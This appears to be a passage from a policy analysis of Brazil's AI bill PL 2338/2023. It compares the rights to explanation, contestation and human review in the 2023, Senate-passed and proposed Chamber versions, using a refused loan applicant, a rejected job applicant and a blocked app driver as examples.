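By May 2024, a revised text in the Senate's temporary AI committee had removed some of the protections discussed here. In its submission of 8 May, Idec complained that the new text replaced article 12 with only a "timid" mention in article 8, and asked the committee to restore the whole article. It also argued that companies should stop using a system if they cannot correct its discriminatory bias or if it is too opaque for anyone to check.

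The loss mattered even though the revised text kept a definition of indirect discrimination, because a definition doesn't prohibit anything. An applicant could still have invoked the Convention or the LGPD, but she would have lost a clear rule against discriminatory AI systems.

Idec also thought the definition was too narrow because it protected only people belonging to a specific group. It argued that a neutral rule could be used to persecute one person, so the law should refer to an affected "subject or group". This wording would protect individuals whom the definition left out, but it fits awkwardly with the concept of indirect discrimination, which is normally identified by comparing groups, as in the postcode example. Deliberate persecution of one person is closer to direct discrimination or abuse.

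The exception in Idec's proposed wording is less demanding than the one in the 2023 text, because it would excuse a practice that is not "abusive and unlawful" without requiring a reasonable and legitimate justification. A lender might find this easier to satisfy, and a court would still need another test to decide what is unlawful.

Its objection on credit scoring is more persuasive. The 2023 bill listed credit scoring as high-risk, but the revised text did not mention it, and Idec asked for it to be restored. Without that label, a lender would not automatically have to carry out an impact assessment, and perhaps nobody would compare its refusal rates for Black and white applicants.

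## 2024 to 2026: what the Senate changed and the wait in the Chamber

The text the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 did not put credit scoring back on the high-risk list. The list mattered more than it had in 2023, because the new text gives the rights to explanation, contestation and human review only to people affected by high-risk systems. The Senate adopted the version its temporary AI committee had approved five days earlier, changing only some wording in article 44. The official record of Pacheco's bill lists only four senators who voted against it.

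### Rights for everyone and rights for some

Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Rol de Direitos* (2025), a paper for deputies, sets out articles 5 to 11 of the Senate text beside the coalition's preferred wording. Article 5 gives three rights to any affected person or group, whatever the system's risk level: information about their interactions with AI, privacy, and protection from unlawful or abusive discrimination. Article 6 grants the other three only for high-risk systems.

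| | Text filed in 2023 | Text passed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | All systems | All systems except those used only for cybersecurity and cyberdefence |
| Protection from discrimination | All systems | All systems |
| Explanation | All systems, within 15 days, or 30 in complex cases | High-risk systems, within a "reasonable" time |
| Contestation | All systems, if the effect is significant | High-risk systems |
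| Human review | All systems, if the effect is significant, unless provably impossible | High-risk systems, depending on context, risk and the state of technology |
| Company's first risk assessment | Compulsory | Voluntary |

The right to notice also covers less than it did. In 2023 it covered what the system does, who operates it and what part humans play. Article 5 now requires information about the interaction, including the fact that it is automated, and CDR wants deputies to add the system's capabilities and limits. The 2023 text left open whether trade secrets are protected when a company explains a result. Article 6 settles this in the companies' favour by expressly protecting them.

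Some changes help affected people. Groups as well as individuals now hold the rights, and article 6 doesn't require a result to have a significant effect before someone can contest it. The Senate also kept the definition of indirect discrimination, but only for practices that are "abusive or unlawful", according to Zanatta and Rielli (2024) in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis for Data Privacy Brasil.

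The voluntary risk assessment could make it harder for people harmed by AI to exercise their rights. Under the 2023 text, a person harmed by a wrongly labelled system still had her individual rights. Now she may have to show that the system is high-risk before she can demand an explanation, and that explanation might have been her best evidence. A company can't legally avoid article 6 just by not assessing its product, because the bill lists the high-risk uses. But in borderline cases, the company has little reason to ask whether its system is high-risk.

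In *Classificação de Riscos* (2025), Coalizão Direitos na Rede therefore asks the Chamber to make the assessment compulsory. It argues that this would not slow research, because the bill exempts systems still in development or testing. Sectoral regulators could also simplify or waive the assessment for start-ups and small firms.

### What qualifies human review

Article 5 of Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), the text as filed, already made the right to human involvement depend on "context" and the state of technology. The Senate kept this loose qualification, added "risk" to it and dropped the stricter test in article 10, which excused a company only if human review was provably impossible.

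Another paragraph of article 6 ties all three high-risk rights to the state of technology, although companies must always take "effective and proportional" measures. A company might argue that nobody yet knows how to explain its model's results. Coalizão Direitos na Rede replies that a system without minimal explainability should not be in use at all. This reply is strong when an employer could screen applicants with a simpler model, but harder to accept for a diagnostic tool that finds tumours doctors would miss, even if they cannot fully explain how it works.

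Article 8 covers general human oversight of high-risk systems. It excuses companies from oversight that is provably impossible or would take "disproportionate effort", provided they adopt effective alternatives. Companies could use the second exception to make the same argument about cost that the 2019 veto relied on. Strictly, though, the exception concerns the people who supervise a system, so an employer should not be able to use it to refuse one applicant's request for review.

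CDR would reverse the rule and keep any such system off the market. Unless regulators accepted supervision of the whole fleet, that might exclude some driverless cars, which are on the high-risk list and brake faster than any supervisor could react.

The rights chapter also no longer includes the 2023 rule that a human must make the final decision when a result is irreversible or could endanger life. Under Article 8, supervisors need only be able to prioritize managing irreversible risks and impacts.

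### The loan applicant and the high-risk list

The Senate text removes most of what the 2023 bill offered the refused loan applicant. She would still have the right to know that she was dealing with an AI system, and she could still complain of discrimination. But the bill would give her no right to an explanation, a challenge or a human reviewer unless a loan counted as an "essential" private service, a separate entry on the high-risk list. She could argue that it does, but the bank would answer that the Senate text omits credit scoring, which the 2023 text named. If she lost, she would be left with article 20 of the LGPD, which allows software to carry out the review and may not help her at all if a branch manager made the final decision.

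A rejected job applicant would be much better off, because the list still includes recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the evaluation of workers. She could demand all three rights from an employer whose software worked much like the bank's.

The authorities could later add credit scoring to the high-risk uses under article 15. They would first have to allow public participation and study the effects of the change, and each sector's regulator would decide technical questions for its own market. The central bank, one of those regulators, advised the veto of human review in 2019, so it may not be eager to classify bank lending as high-risk.

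### Guedes's objections and the lobbying

Five months before the vote, Guedes had asked the senators to restore credit scoring. She spoke on 2 July 2024 about a draft published two weeks earlier, according to the hearing transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). She said CDR's working group supported the draft, and she praised its basic rights, its measures against structural discrimination and its choice of the ANPD as coordinating authority. She then made two criticisms that she called the most urgent.

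Guedes argued that people need credit to exercise many other rights, and that research had already shown that automated lending could discriminate, though she didn't name the research in her testimony. She also wanted the bill to ban real-time facial recognition in public places, without exceptions for policing or criminal justice. She said that it reinforced discrimination against Black people and residents of poor outlying districts, and that it had wasted public money because it worked badly.

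The Senate accepted neither request. Article 13 prohibits real-time biometric identification in public, but lets the police use it in criminal investigations with a judge's permission, in searches for victims and missing people, in response to serious threats and during certain crimes in progress. They may also use it to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants. This last exception is broad, because looking for one wanted person in a crowd means scanning everybody. The 2023 text would have required a specific federal law before the police could use this technology.

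Coalizão Direitos na Rede adds that the bill assigns no risk level to these permitted uses, so it is unclear which safeguards apply to them. The coalition cites press reports of mistaken identifications, including a man detained at a stadium and an older man in São Paulo whom a system confused with a fugitive. The reports show that such errors happen in Brazil, but not how often they happen.

By the hearing of 3 December 2024, Guedes was more worried. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she said the draft of 28 November contained "a necessary minimum", citing its prohibitions, open-ended list of high-risk uses, impact assessments, supervision system, and protections for workers, the environment and copyright. But she said the bill was becoming "dehydrated", with less attention to fundamental rights in each new report. She mainly blamed lobbying by large technology companies and industry.

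The drafts support her description. The high-risk list in July included the recommendation systems that internet platforms use to keep people engaged, but the approved list does not. Two days after she spoke, the committee also removed a duty on developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before selling their systems. Zanatta and Rielli report that the chapter on rights did not change in that round, so her verdict on the November draft applies to the rights the Senate passed.

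The evidence on who caused the changes is more mixed. Zanatta and Rielli say that the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed worker protections at the request of the National Confederation of Industry (CNI). Brasil de Fato reported that CNI, Google and Meta resisted the bill before the committee vote. In another article, it attributed an earlier failure to vote on the report to lobbying by technology companies and CNI, but also to opposition from the right and far right. Gomes cited freedom of expression as his reason for removing risks to "information integrity" from the criteria for new high-risk uses.

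Nobody has shown in the same way who was behind the removal of credit scoring. The banking federation Febraban supported the final report, as Gomes pointed out when he presented it, but so did CDR.

On the day of the Senate vote, Guedes told Brasil de Fato that the text secured the minimum for the safe use of AI and that the Chamber should deal with further amendments and topics. She considered approval urgent because companies were already developing and using these systems in Brazil. The bill she backed left out both changes she had called most urgent in July. Supporting it was a reasonable compromise if the Chamber acted soon and was willing to strengthen the text.

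### The guarantee that workers lost

At the December hearing, Renan Kalil, a labour prosecutor who coordinates work on employment fraud and belongs to his institution's AI group, said the new version of the bill had cut the list of workers' rights. The list was in article 56 of an earlier draft, and only three items remained in article 58 of the new version. The deletions included a requirement for human review of automated decisions that affect workers' lives, according to the Senado Federal transcript.

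Kalil gave the example of drivers and couriers who work through apps. A platform can suspend or block them without a clear reason, which cuts off their income. If they complain, the company rarely gives a satisfactory answer, so they have to go to court to learn the reason. He asked the senators to restore the explanation and the human review.

Article 6 would still give workers some protection, because the high-risk list covers systems that manage workers or control access to self-employment. A blocked driver could argue that the app's software falls in one of these categories and ask for a human reviewer. But the platform could dispute the classification, and her right would be subject to the qualifications about context, risk and technology, whereas the deleted provision covered her situation directly.

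Zanatta and Rielli also record the loss of rules to limit mass layoffs and of a right for workers to take part in impact assessments. The remaining provisions on work mostly require public authorities to draw up guidelines on matters such as job losses, training and collective bargaining. These guidelines may influence employers, but a blocked driver cannot use them to get her account back.

### Innovation and the Consumer Defence Code

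Opponents argued that the bill would hold back innovation. Senator Marcos Rogério proposed amendments to remove all the worker protections, which he said created "excessive bureaucracy" and could hinder adoption. Gomes rejected the amendments. The federal audit court's warning, recorded in the Senado Federal papers, was more moderate because the court accepted flexible rules.

Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, raised a more practical version of the objection at the July hearing. He said that effective human oversight is expensive and that the bill did not make clear what skills or powers the overseers should have. He added that AI systems may change daily, so each assessment soon goes out of date, and that an explanation that satisfies one user may mean nothing to another. He feared that monitoring a system could cost more than running it.

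Guedes replied to the general objection at both hearings by comparing the bill to the Consumer Defence Code, which became law in 1990. Opponents of the Code said during the debate in Congress that it would stop Brazil from advancing. She argued that the country did not fall behind, that companies kept innovating under rules that made them responsible for safety, and that Brazilians now encounter far fewer defective products that explode and injure people.

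The analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks that regulation and innovation are incompatible. It doesn't show that the code was cheap, or that it caused all of the improvement in safety, since better engineering may have made products safer anyway. It also doesn't show which products companies decided not to launch. Guedes gave no figures on these points. She said that people who present innovation and regulation as opposites usually have an interest in doing so, which may be true of some lobbyists but doesn't answer Meira's points about cost.

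A person whose appliance explodes knows that something went wrong, but an applicant with an unfairly low score may see only a refusal, and without an explanation she can't tell whether she has a complaint. An AI law modelled on consumer safety would therefore need stronger rights to information than a law about appliances does. The analogy thus supports Guedes's wider case better than it supports the text that the Senate passed.

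As evidence on cost, she told a Senado Federal hearing in July that the European Commission had estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Commission, which had proposed that law, forecast extra regulatory costs of close to zero in sectors that already had similar duties and 5% to 10% elsewhere. She did not say what the second percentage was a share of. These forecasts fit the Senate text better than the 2023 bill, because the Senate made compliance cheaper partly by giving fewer people the rights to explanation and review, which had applied to many more systems in the 2023 bill.

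Her replies on flexibility are more persuasive. She pointed out that regulators could update the high-risk list without a new law, and that the bill had incentives for start-ups and small companies. The bill also provides for sandboxes, in which companies can test products for a limited time under relaxed rules. These features address much of the audit court's concern. They are less useful to someone waiting for an explanation, because Congress has left the regulator to set the deadline based on the system's complexity and the company's size.

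Rodrigo Badaró, who spoke for the Brazilian bar association at the same hearing, argued that regulation would provide legal certainty. Courts, prosecutors and other public bodies were already discussing or writing their own AI rules, and he feared that without a general law companies would face a confusing mix of them. That argument should appeal to businesses too, but it supports having some general law and gives little guidance on how many rights the law should include.

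### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, more than three months after the vote. The Chamber set up a special committee on AI, and in August CDR began sending it short papers with proposed amendments. The proposals are the coalition's, and Guedes, its focal point on AI, is not named as their author.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede says that having a chapter on rights is non-negotiable. It accepts that rights should vary with risk, but it wants to move human review into article 5, where it would apply to every system. It also wants people to have the right to know when a company uses their data to train AI, and to refuse that use.

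Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) proposes that the other rights reserved for high-risk systems apply to any system once someone demonstrates danger or actual harm. This would help people whom low-risk systems harm in unexpected ways, but the harm may be difficult to prove. A refused borrower may need the explanation to show that the refusal harmed her unfairly, and a bank would say that turning down a loan is not harm in itself. Putting credit scoring back on the high-risk list, which CDR also requests, would protect her more reliably.

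Data Privacy Brasil (2025) followed in October with its own chapter-by-chapter rewording of the bill for the committee's advisers. Both organisations had supported the text's approval and were now trying to fix it.

The bill must go back to the Senate if the Chamber amends it. Deputies who want to restore credit scoring or the workers' guarantee risk further delay and a second round of the same lobbying. If they pass the Senate text unchanged, Brazil gets its law sooner, but with narrower rights for affected people.

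The Chamber had done neither by the autumn of 2026. After delays in June and July, the bill was still under discussion on 1 October, Senado Notícias reported. Until Congress finishes with the bill, people who want to challenge an automated decision have to rely mainly on the LGPD and other existing laws.

In June 2026, while the AI bill waited, a Chamber committee approved a separate, narrower consumer bill on human review and bias audits. If it becomes law, it might cover the loan applicant before the AI bill does, since she is a customer of the bank. It would apply less clearly to a driver blocked by an app or a family denied a public benefit by an automated system.
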